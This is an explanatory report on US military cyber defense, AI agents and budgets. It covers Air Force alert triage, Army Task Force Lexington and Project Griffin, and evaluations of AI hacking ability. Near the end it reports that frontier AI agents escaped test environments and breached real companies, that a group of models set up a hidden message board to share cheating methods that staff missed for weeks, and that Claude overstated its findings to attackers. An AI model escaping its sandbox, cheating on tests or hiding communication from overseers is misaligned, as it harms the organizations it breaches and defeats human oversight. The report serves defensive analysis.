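| Purpose | Amount sought for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|
| Missiles, bombs and rockets | $4.15 billion |
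| Spare parts and other aircraft readiness | $1.98 billion |
| Construction | $1.73 billion |
| Repair and upkeep of buildings | $1.42 billion |
| Exercises and regional operations | $334 million |
| Training ranges and aircraft support equipment | $327 million |

No item names network sensors or AI tools, for the command or anyone else. The closest is $66 million for an operations building for the 361st Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Group at Hurlburt Field, Florida. The named items add up to the published total, leaving no unexplained sum that could cover the tools, although the Air Force might have sent Congress a separate classified list.

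The request was large enough to qualify, since the Air Force asked for $14.5 million for a military dog kennel in Georgia and $8 million to connect some of its passenger jets to Starlink, the satellite internet service. Perhaps the command never submitted its request, or senior officers turned it down in favour of missiles and spare parts. The command could also have found money elsewhere. Public information doesn't show which of these happened.

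The fiscal 2027 list is less informative because it includes no equipment of any kind, so the absence of sensors reveals very little about how the Air Force ranked them. Breaking Defense's *No unfunded requirements in FY27, say some services, COCOMs* reported that the list consists of 41 construction projects worth $1.7 billion. One is a $182 million "multi-domain operations complex" at Beale Air Force Base, California, home of the command's U-2 spy planes. The Pentagon's main request was a record $1.5 trillion, and several services and commands told Congress that they had no unfunded needs.

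### Looking for the tools in the main budget

The main budget could also include tools for the command, but they are hard to find there because the Air Force arranges its budget by programme rather than by the command that will use the equipment. The closest lines are the two that include IDCS, but both also pay for other things, and the kits were in development before Hensley's request.

A much smaller budget line seems closer to what he described. HigherGov's *Cyber Security Initiative* summarises a research programme to combine data and analysis from network sensors, so that teams defending Air Force missions can share information about threats. The fiscal 2026 request was $0.3 million, which might pay for one or two engineers for a year.

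The Department of the Air Force requested a total of $338.8 billion for fiscal 2027. In *DAF’s IT, Cybersecurity, Modernization Priorities for FY27*, Collins (2026) highlights $44 million in research money for the cybersecurity of weapon systems. The money could help with one of Hensley's worries, the growing dependence of aircraft and weapons on networks, but Collins doesn't connect it to the command.

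The public summaries therefore show money for the same general purposes, but none links an amount to the September 2024 request. The command may still have obtained tools. It could have paid for a small AI contract from the money it uses to run its networks, without a budget line that mentions AI. US Cyber Command, which has its own AI budget, could also have supplied tools. Most of these figures are also budget requests, and Congress sometimes provides a very different amount, as it did for the IDCS research line in 2024.

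### The plan to raise Air Forces Cyber

A higher position in the Air Force might have helped the command win more money. On 12 February 2024 Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, announced that Air Forces Cyber would leave Air Combat Command and become a service component command, reporting directly to the secretary and the chief of staff, the service's top general. The move was one of 24 changes intended to prepare the department for competition with China.

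According to DefenseScoop's *What will the elevation of Air Forces Cyber look like?* (2024), Kennedy, who led the command at the time, said that cyber operations affected every part of the department. Bill Marion, a former deputy chief information officer of the Air Force, gave a more practical reason: Air Combat Command's main business is fighter aircraft, and paying for cyber from within it had always been a "budgetary challenge". Charles Moore, a retired general and former deputy head of US Cyber Command, agreed that the new command could compete for people and money at a higher level, but added that it would still have to make a good case to get more of either.

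Another objection was that Air Force headquarters mostly makes policy and isn't used to supervising daily operations. It was also unclear how the new organisation would buy its equipment. Congress complained in the fiscal 2024 spending law that the Air Force had not provided a thorough justification, a full plan or detailed costs for the reorganisation. It required a briefing 30 days before any changes and asked its auditors for a report.

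Kendall had promised to elevate only the cyber part of the 16th Air Force, so the hardest question was what would happen to the rest. Moore expected the reconnaissance aircraft and the weather forecasters to go elsewhere, leaving a smaller command for cyber operations, information operations and signals intelligence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As Questions Hang Over the 16th Air Force* quotes Hensley saying in August 2024 that a decision was "pretty close". He wanted to keep the legal powers for military, intelligence and cyber operations in one organisation. He thought separate commands could still do the work, but more slowly.

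The division between two headquarters before 2019 supported his view, because it had caused trouble over who commanded whom. Cook was less worried about a split, and told SIGNAL Media that the units would still have to work together because they relied on the same infrastructure. This shared infrastructure is also a reason to have one office choose the sensors, whichever command the analysts belong to.

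Hensley told Albon that moving people around could delay his September 2024 request, but that reporting to the secretary would signal strong support and might bring more money and flexibility. McGovern (2024) reports in *SECAF Kendall visits headquarters of IW warriors* that Kendall visited the command at the end of October and spent an hour answering its staff's questions and updating them on the plan.

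Kendall left office in January 2025. On 6 February the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to stop all planning for the reorganisation, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defense Secretary Orders Air Force to Pause All Reorg Planning* reported. The promotion of Air Forces Cyber was among the paused changes, according to *Air Force's Big Reorganization Effort Focused on China Paused by Defense Secretary* (2025). In the same article Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, said the Air Force would most likely return to its old structure because the plan's main supporter had left.

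The move was "still pending" in July 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Creates New Deputy Chief Role for Cyber and Comms*. That month the Air Force created a separate headquarters post for communications and cyber systems, which had shared a deputy chief of staff with intelligence. The new post gave cyber a senior advocate at the Pentagon without moving the command.

In December 2025 Kendall's successor, Troy Meink, and the chief of staff, Gen. Ken Wilsbach, cancelled much of the remaining plan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Update on recent DAF efforts*, the air forces for the Middle East and North America would stay numbered air forces instead of becoming service component commands. A former defence official told Defense One that Hegseth's order to cut the number of generals had probably doomed many of the proposed organisations (*Air Force leaders axe major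 China-focused organizational efforts*, 2025).

The official summary doesn't mention Air Forces Cyber. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's 'Re-Optimization'* counted 19 changes that affected the Air Force or the department as a whole. Eight would continue, ten had ended and one went unaddressed. The unaddressed change may well be the promotion of Air Forces Cyber, but the magazine doesn't identify it.

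The command's own announcements suggest that the promotion never took place, though the Air Force does not appear to have formally cancelled it since then. In June 2026 Cook still called the command "our Numbered Air Force". On 3 September Air Combat Command posted Guzman's account of the command's new defensive plan on its own website, under the command's old name. The account still lists intelligence, weather forecasting and cryptologic work among the command's duties, so the feared split doesn't seem to have happened either. The command's stated size fell from 49,000 in June to 45,000 in September, but the number of locations stayed at 123, so the drop looks more like a new count than the loss of whole wings. In late 2026 the command still seems to be making its case for sensors and AI inside an organisation whose main concern is fighter aircraft.

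## What the Army and US Cyber Command are doing about the same problem

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, also collects more data than its analysts can read. In 2026 it began giving some of this work to AI agents, and by August they were searching live military networks under human supervision. The Army then chose two companies to develop agents that could respond to an attack as well as find it. US Cyber Command, which draws forces from both services, asked Congress for about 28 times as much money for AI as it had the year before.

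### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026. Its head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, revealed the task force on 19 August at TechNet Augusta, a military technology conference in Georgia. It then had eight to ten members, a mix of civilians and service members who work only on AI under a lieutenant colonel, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. Eubank said some of his staff had visited experts on the West Coast and learned that the best way to start was with a small group that had no other duties.

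The team builds each agent to fill a "work role", the military's term for a defined cyber job. The first roles included developers, data engineers, host analysts (who examine individual computers for signs of an intruder) and exploitation analysts (who look for ways into a target's network). By October the task force had "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

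Eubank's descriptions of the training, there and in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, fit together roughly like this:

1. The team gives an agent a work role and a job qualification record, the checklist that the Army uses to certify a person for that job.
2. It trains the agent to the standard it sets for people.
3. The agent carries out operations in a sandbox, a closed test environment.
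4. The agent moves to the Army's part of the Pentagon's network, where a person watches it work.
5. People check the results, correct any mistakes and retrain the agent before its next task.

A checklist written for human analysts defines the job well, but using it to test an AI system is risky. Examiners can test a person on a few hard skills and assume the easy ones, whereas a language model can pass the hard parts and then make an error that no trained analyst would. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, for example, models took a search that returned no results as a sign that nothing had happened.

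Eubank said that a corrected agent "retrains itself", which could mean changing the underlying model or only its instructions and the software around it. Either change can break something that used to work, so the team would need to repeat its earlier tests after each correction.

The task force created and trained its first agents in about 45 days. By August, Army Cyber Command had 17 "agentic mission elements" at work and a red team of agents that attacks the Army's own systems to find weaknesses. It isn't clear how many agents make up an element.

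Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that people in Army Cyber Command watch the agents do routine tasks, and that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Deciding task by task is sensible, because an agent that can safely search logs might still be bad at deciding which computer to disconnect. In August, Eubank described people as "in and on the loop". A person *on* the loop can step in, but the agent doesn't wait for approval. In October, he said that all work still had a human in the loop. The teams of agents check in with human teams every day. A fast agent can do a lot between check-ins, so it matters which actions need permission, and the Army does not appear to have published those rules.

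Eubank has "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable general AI models, partly because of their price. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and an agent that searches logs all day uses many of them. Cheaper models let the task force run more agents for the same money, though they may do worse on difficult cases, where a careful intruder is most likely to hide.

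### Project Griffin

Project Griffin began with a war game, for which the Army brought executives from 14 companies to the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reported that the companies included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS), and that the scenario was a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, said the companies had to respond to thousands of simultaneous attacks by autonomous software.

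The exercise produced about 20 ideas, which the Army narrowed to three, as Pugh explained in AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. One of the three, Griffin, is about automatic response. Another includes agents that deceive attackers and an upgrade to Panoptic Junction, an existing AI system that identifies possible threats, so that it can also act on them. The third would have agents assess the security of the Army's network and its suppliers.

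The Army published its call for Griffin on 20 August as a commercial solutions opening, the quick method that the 16th Air Force also uses, and gave companies a week to reply. More than 100 did. The Army cut them to ten and then two, and Pugh expected to announce the winners on 16 October. The announcement came in the last week of October, when *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) named the winners as AWS and World Wide Technology (WWT), a technology services company. Their pilot is worth $2.6 million in total. WWT is working with another company, Crogl, to connect AI agents to the tools and data that cyber teams already use. AWS's share of the work is less clear.

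At the prices Tsegai and colleagues found for AI investigations, $2.6 million would pay for investigating 10 to 65 days of the Air Force's alerts, even if none of it were spent on development. That is enough for a trial but not for a service-wide system. According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned companies against offering a cheap pilot that became expensive later.

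The companies have to help build the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON), which should take in data from the Army's network sensors, separate real threats from false alarms and respond through security software such as Microsoft Defender. The call lists seven kinds of response, from temporarily blocking traffic at a firewall to repairing a vulnerability. If the supply-office computer were on an Army base, IRON could cut its connection to the strange address while an analyst was still opening the alert. For now, Pugh wants the agents to respond "in conjunction with a human operator", perhaps moving to full autonomy later. He acknowledged that this raises legal and policy questions.

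Administrators must be able to set "confidence thresholds", which determine how sure the software has to be before it takes each level of action. The Army has not published any values, but simple decision theory shows what they should depend on. If *p* is the probability that some activity is an attack, *L* is the loss if nobody stops a real attack, and *C* is the cost of blocking something harmless, then blocking is the better choice when:

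$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

Suppose a theft from the supply office would do 99 times as much harm as interrupting a backup. The software should then block the transfer if there is more than a 1% chance it is a theft. For a fuel pump, a mistaken shutdown might do as much harm as an attack, which would put the threshold at 50%.

This only works if the software's confidence estimates are accurate, which is hard to achieve when attacks are rare. About 1% of the earlier hypothetical detector's flags were real attacks, so an agent that blocked everything the detector flagged would interrupt harmless work 2,500 times a day. Stopping the real attacks would roughly make up for those interruptions if every case were like the backup, but the interruptions would be disastrous if every case involved fuel pumps.

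The Army has asked for safeguards against such mistakes. IRON must keep a complete record of its actions, offer an "undo" function and have a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher levels within seconds. The switch can't reverse an action that has already finished. Undoing a firewall block restores the connection but not the work that a unit lost in the meantime, and a security update that crashes an old server may take much longer to reverse.

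### US Cyber Command's request for $138 million

US Cyber Command's first "AI for Cyber Operations" request was for $5 million in fiscal 2026, to try out commercial AI and develop standards for labelling data so that AI tools could use it, MeriTalk reported. The fiscal 2027 request was $138 million. The 2,660% increase partly reflects the small starting figure. The first $5 million was also moved from Cyber Command's operating budget, so its AI work was not starting from nothing.

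The budget documents promise "measurable" improvements in four areas, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026):

- **Intelligence:** faster processing of large datasets and better tracking of adversaries.
- **Offence:** automated planning and faster development of targets.
- **Defence:** faster analysis of malware, including for teams that hunt on allies' networks, and standard reports.
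- **Shared foundations:** model training, AI assurance (checking that systems work reliably and safely), technical staff and frameworks for running agents.

Cyber Command created an AI task force in its Cyber National Mission Force in 2024, after Congress required a five-year AI plan. It would use the 2027 money to set up similar groups across the organisation. It would also give staff access to large language models on networks at several levels of classification. Only part of this would help with Hensley's problem, because faster malware analysis helps once somebody has found the malware, and finding it among millions of alerts is harder.

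Cyber Command expects funding for the programme to fall to $124 million in fiscal 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. That would make sense if most of the early money went on building things whose running costs were later covered by other budgets. But agents still cost money to run once they are working, as the Army's worries about tokens show, so the later figures may be too low.

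Congress had not decided on the request by late November. McDougall (2026) reported in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* that three of the four House and Senate committees had marked up the defence budget by August. The House Appropriations Committee had passed its defence bill by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June, according to *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). The committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $2.2 billion for Cyber Command's operations and the growth of its offensive capabilities. The $138 million AI request is in the research budget, so the $2.2 billion figure does not show how the committee treated it.

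The Senate's total is also a poor guide to whether a small research programme will be funded. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.073 trillion, almost exactly what the president requested for the programmes in the bill. But it adds about $92 billion for priorities such as munitions and drones, so the committee apparently cut a similar amount elsewhere. A small research programme could easily be among those cuts.

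Congress had still not settled the year's defence spending on 23 November, according to *Coons* (Beinart, 2026). The Pentagon was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually holds spending near the previous year's level and prevents new projects. Under those rules, Cyber Command could probably continue its existing pilots but not expand them as much as it had planned.

### A new AI chief and "home brew" tools

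In September 2026 Ronzelle Green became Cyber Command's chief AI officer. Green had led research and development at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and maps, and is also a rear admiral in the Coast Guard Reserve. Green replaced Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, the first chief AI officer, who had held the job for about ten months. Novotny had pushed Cyber Command to embrace AI, according to *NGA official takes top AI job at Cyber Command* (Graham, 2026).

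Green took over a scattered AI effort at Cyber Command. In *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, Matishak (2026) quotes an unnamed Cyber Command official as saying, "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing." Other unnamed sources wanted Green to bring the projects together. These are a few anonymous views, but Matishak also found that current and former officials couldn't say where Cyber Command's AI work was centred.

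Separate experiments are useful early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, but they can make it harder for one unit to use another's successful tool later. An agent built for the Army's security data platform, Gabriel Nimbus, would probably need changes before it could search ELICSAR, the Air Force's equivalent, unless both stored their records in the same way. New AI task forces across Cyber Command could make the problem worse if each builds its own tools. The data standards in the original $5 million programme would help units share them.

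Eubank said that Lexington was already sharing its tools with other military cyber organisations. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton leads the Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides shared networks for the Pentagon. He argued in November that the military couldn't move fast enough without a standard architecture (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*).

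### The Army's case for agents, and the danger of losing control

The Army's main argument for agents is speed. Sok said that the Army analysed and responded to threats "at the human speed" and needed to do so at machine speed, because attackers were using AI too. If an intruder's software can move from one computer to the next in seconds, an analyst who approves a block ten minutes later may be too late, however good the advice was. This is a better argument for automating quick, reversible actions, such as temporary blocks, than for automating everything, because decisions such as whether to rebuild a server can usually wait.

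In Breaking Defense's *Army cyber defenses need ‘dedicated funding’ for AI, top official says* (2026), Pugh also argued that AI "has to be more advantageous for defenders", while admitting that opinions differed. Pugh is surely right that defenders would be at a disadvantage without AI, but having it won't necessarily put them ahead.

Eubank also made an argument about staffing that resembles Hensley's. He said creating agents was the fastest and easiest way to add to the workforce. The Pentagon was short of 24,000 cyber staff in November, out of a workforce of about 240,000 (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). Filling every vacancy would add only about a tenth to the workforce, far too little to keep up if alerts doubled.

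By the time Eubank revealed Lexington, several leading AI companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Sok called one of these cases a "reality check". He also worried that adversaries might gain a new way into the network by attacking the Army's own agents, which are more useful to an intruder the more they can do to protect the network.

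Eubank answered that the Army treats each agent like a human operator with limited permissions, saying "they're only allowed to do so much." None had strayed by October, and people remained responsible for all risk. Limited permissions are the right starting point because they restrict the damage an agent can do, whatever causes its mistake. But a defensive agent needs broad access, and a red-team agent has to be good at breaking into systems. The companies' agents had also been in restricted environments, so the restrictions need testing.

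The agents' record of no escapes is encouraging but short. After *n* independent tasks with no escape, the usual 95% upper limit on the escape rate is about 3/*n*, so even 1,000 such tasks would be consistent with a rate of three in every 1,000. The Army hasn't said how many tasks its agents have done. It also plans to loosen the guardrails as the agents learn, and a good record under tight limits is weaker evidence of how they will behave under loose ones.

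Other parts of Army Cyber Command want much more independent agents. On 8 October its technology centre and a partner organisation picked one company's bid for ECHOTRIBBLE, a separate programme described in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026). The public description calls for a tool that works with "minimal human oversight", and leaked documents reported by The Intercept describe its main purpose as offensive. The close supervision Eubank described applies to agents already in use, and it may not last.

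### How the Army's approach differs from the Air Force's

The Army has gone further in letting AI act. Some of its tools only advise, including NimbusAI, which looks for threats in Gabriel Nimbus, and GuardianGPT, which lets soldiers question the data in ordinary language, according to the U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon*. Lexington's agents do more of the work themselves, and IRON should eventually carry out the response. The alert-sorting AI that Hensley wanted is more cautious in one way, because it can't disconnect anything. But it still makes the decision when it dismisses an alert that nobody ever sees. If it does so wrongly, the mistake might go unnoticed for months, while an Air Force unit would notice a wrongly blocked connection within minutes.

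Lexington's small in-house team, with some help from industry, builds agents for Army Cyber Command, while Griffin relies on outside companies. The 16th Air Force has mostly looked to companies and universities for new tools, although airmen wrote some of the DCGS prototypes themselves. In-house developers can watch analysts at work and fix an agent the same day. But a team of about ten people may not be able to maintain dozens of agents for long, especially if its best members leave for better-paid jobs.

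The two services may be closer than their public plans suggest. A WWT vice president wrote that the Griffin prototype "mirrors similar efforts" that the company was delivering in the Air Force, but did not identify them. WWT is a supplier describing its own work, so this is only modest evidence that the Air Force has comparable agents. An officer named Nesburg helped change how the Air Force hunts for intruders. That work revealed limits on how far human-led hunting could scale, and Nesburg then studied how agents could improve threat detection, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

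The Army has made more claims about results than the Air Force, but hasn't published much evidence for them. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, so an agent running day and night for two days would be around 20 times as fast. That is far more than the 20–30% savings in most studies of analysts with AI assistants, though those studies measured people working with AI rather than an agent doing a whole task. Ceder doesn't specify the task, the quality of the result or how long people spent checking it.

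Neither service appears to have published how many attacks its AI tools miss or how many harmless events they flag. Griffin could supply some of this data, because IRON must log everything it does. The Army could roughly estimate the false alarm rate by counting how often people undo IRON's actions, and it could stage attacks to find out what IRON misses.

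## The August 2026 plan against attacks run by AI

A week after Eubank revealed the Army's AI task force, Hensley set out how the Air Force meant to cope with AI in the hands of attackers. He spoke on 26 August 2026 in Montgomery, Alabama, at the department's conference on information technology and cyber operations. (The caption of an official photograph by Guzman (2026) puts the speech in 2024, but the photograph's title names the 2026 conference and its file number begins with 260826.)

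AI came up in the 2024 interviews mainly as something the command lacked, but in Montgomery mainly as something attackers had. Hensley said attacks run by AI agents were "possible today", according to Breaking Defense. He described them using the six steps the Air Force follows to strike a physical target: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. He said AI agents had cut the time needed for reconnaissance and writing attack code from months or years to "minutes and seconds", Guzman reported.

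The command is responding with a "campaign plan" for defensive cyber operations. It follows an offensive plan from 2025, which Hensley mentioned but did not describe.

### The four lines of effort

Hensley called hardening the networks the command's "bread and butter". This includes the work that the monitoring crews and cyber protection teams already do, and using specialised equipment to hunt for intruders. These crews and teams would have to notice if an AI agent took over the supply-office computer overnight.

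"Deliberate defense" means deciding which networks to protect first. Hensley's examples were the networks for commanding nuclear forces, global logistics and critical infrastructure. The supply office might get priority if losing its computers would delay aircraft parts, but the base gym would not.

Under "proactive cost imposition", the command wants attacks to have consequences for the attacker. Hensley asked how it could send attackers a message, confuse them, divert them into wasting their time and "attack them for attacking us". He named no techniques, but a decoy such as a folder of fake aircraft manuals would serve. It would waste an agent's time, but its greater benefit would be in detecting attacks. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open the folder, so nearly every alert it raises deserves a look, whereas perhaps one alert in 100,000 in the queue is real.

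Counter-attacking is harder to do well, because an attacker may be working through a hijacked hospital computer and the counter-attack could hit the hospital. Guzman's official account of this line of effort mentions only detecting, disrupting and mitigating malicious activity, not counter-attacks. Public affairs staff may have been more careful than the general, or the command may not have decided how far to go.

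"Defensive architecture design" covers changes to the networks themselves, which the Air Force's chief information officer is driving. It includes zero trust (a security design that checks every user, device and request and assumes an intruder may already be inside), multifactor authentication and microsegmentation, which divides a network into small zones with checks between them. With these in place, a person or AI agent that steals a supply clerk's password shouldn't be able to use it to open a maintenance database in another zone.

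The published accounts of the speech give no budget, deadline or measure of success for any of this.

### What had changed since the 2024 request

Much of the plan repeats earlier ideas. The sensors Hensley described to Albon were meant to provide persistent monitoring, and protecting a few vital networks first is the same idea as putting sensors only at key nodes. The hunting equipment presumably includes the IDCS kits. The command is still seeking help from companies and universities.

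Cost imposition and architecture are new in the 2026 plan. The 2024 request was about detecting intruders, while the new plan also aims to limit what they can do once they are in. That is a sensible addition for a command whose sensors are behind schedule, because these limits work even when no one is monitoring the network.

Published accounts of the plan contain surprisingly little about AI tools and sensors. Hensley said "We must field defenses that move just as fast", which implies a good deal of automation. But Breaking Defense, Guzman and the trade-press summary *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks* (Bennet, 2026) don't mention AI triage, the 2.5 million daily alerts or a purchase of new sensors. AI tools and sensors would both belong under hardening, and Hensley may have discussed them in unreported parts of the speech.

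Attackers' use of AI worsens the existing problem of too many alerts. Yang and colleagues studied alerts at a US supercomputing centre and found that 27% came from failed attacks. If the Air Force's mix is similar and AI doubles the number of failed attacks, the command would get about 675,000 more alerts a day.

### Minutes, hours or months

The whole plan is based on the claim that AI has cut months of work to minutes or seconds, but the evidence supports a weaker version of that claim.

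The most detailed public account of a real attack is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to break into organisations. The group targeted about 30, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, by Anthropic's estimate.

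In one example in the report, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, getting in and looking around, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude took 2 to 6 hours to extract and sort the contents of a database, with 5 to 20 minutes of human review. It carried out single actions at a rate of several a second. The gain in scale may matter more than the gain in speed, because at those ratios one person could in principle keep about 18 to 30 such jobs going at once.

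Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated what it had found, reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the group had to check its claims. Anthropic considered these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The obstacle shrank quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to take over without human help. AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first complete success on a range called The Last Ones, in April 2026. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Later results came from AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May and AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra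 and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) in December:

| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower (focused on operational technology) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
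| December | Zero Energy (stronger security, no planted way in) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy was a much harder test. The designers had deliberately left a route for the model to find on the earlier ranges but left none on this one, and they took advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median cost per takeover was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

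So an agent that broke into the base network at three in the morning might finish at about 8.18, when the supply clerk starts work. That is alarmingly fast, but it is more than five hours, not the minutes in Hensley's comparison. There isn't good evidence for the "months" in that comparison either. Nobody timed people on Zero Energy, and the institute estimated that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours, or two or three working days. Developing an attack on a well-protected military system may well have taken months, and frontier models may now do it far faster, but these tests didn't measure that.

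A different measure gives a better idea of the pace of change. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that it completes with a given reliability, in this case 80%. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown from *H*₀ to:

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

In November 2025 the institute put *d* at 8 months, which means growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it revised *d* to 4.7 months, or nearly six times a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends and more or less broke the test. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. (A 12-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage. The model itself may need far less time.)

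All these tests were easier for the attacker because nobody was defending the networks. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the designers intended. The institute also turned off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. But it limited the models to one small network with no real users to trick, and it regards the results as a minimum.

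Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, examined one of the missing skills. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evasion, presumably the avoidance of detection, it scored only 52%, against 51% for the older model. Irregular also saw no success against "fully hardened" targets, which seems slightly inconsistent with the same model's perfect record on Zero Energy three months later. The two testers may mean different things by a hardened target, and the accidental head start probably helped.

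The evasion score matters to the command because sensors are still worth buying if models have become much better at breaking in but hardly any better at hiding. The speed of attacks matters too. A triage system that puts the right alert in front of an analyst within half an hour is fast enough against an attack that takes five hours. Only an attack that takes minutes would require software that blocks it automatically. The measured speeds therefore support the 2024 request for better triage at least as well as they support a race to "machine speed", although a margin of a few hours may not last long.

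### Agents that left their test environments

By the time Hensley spoke, AI agents had also broken into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, as Mousicos reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (2026). The models were supposed to be taking tests, and Anthropic's escaped from theirs, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026).

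That spring, a group of models at OpenAI that had been given questions about cybersecurity began swapping notes on how to cheat, using a message board they had set up inside the company's systems. Staff missed this for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). This is not encouraging for a monitoring team on an air base, since a company that builds frontier models should be better placed than almost anyone to spot odd behaviour by them.

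Google and Meta had similar incidents over the summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of the four companies' cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The Hugging Face breach was more worrying. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a model that found previously unknown vulnerabilities, left its test environment and broke into another company's working network. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that wants the government to spend more on AI for cyber operations, but OpenAI had itself disclosed the incident.

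These cases partly answer the objection that the institute's networks were artificial, because AI agents broke into working systems at real companies with no human attacker directing them. The cases don't show how often such an attack would succeed, because the AI companies have not published how many systems their models tried and failed to enter.

### Whether anybody was talking about frontier models

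"Was anybody talking about frontier AI models six months ago? No," Hensley told the conference. He gave the same answer for the year before. People were already talking about these models at both times, so neither answer was literally true.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models, including their cyber abilities, since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models could complete just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and later reached 50%. Anthropic published a report on the misuse of its models on 27 August 2025, almost exactly a year before the speech, and its account of the espionage campaign on 13 November. By late February 2026, six months before the speech, that account had been public for three months.

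Hensley may have meant only that few people expected a model to take over a whole network by itself, which is easier to defend. No model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026. By July, researchers had found attackers using AI to identify flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions, as DiMolfetta reported in *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached "Critical", the top level of its scale for cyber risk. The spring and summer of 2026 were a turning point, but the Chinese group had already handed most of an espionage campaign to an AI model in September 2025, and Anthropic had said so publicly.

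How early the command noticed matters because, under the budget timetable that applied in 2024, a need it first identified in August 2026 would ordinarily not be funded until fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028. If the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow more than fortyfold before then.

Hensley's prediction about what comes next was better supported. He warned of "fast followers" who learn from the leading developers' work and build more powerful tools of their own. In November 2026 the NCSC attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to widely available attack software, combined with either cheap open models, which anyone can download, or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

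### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

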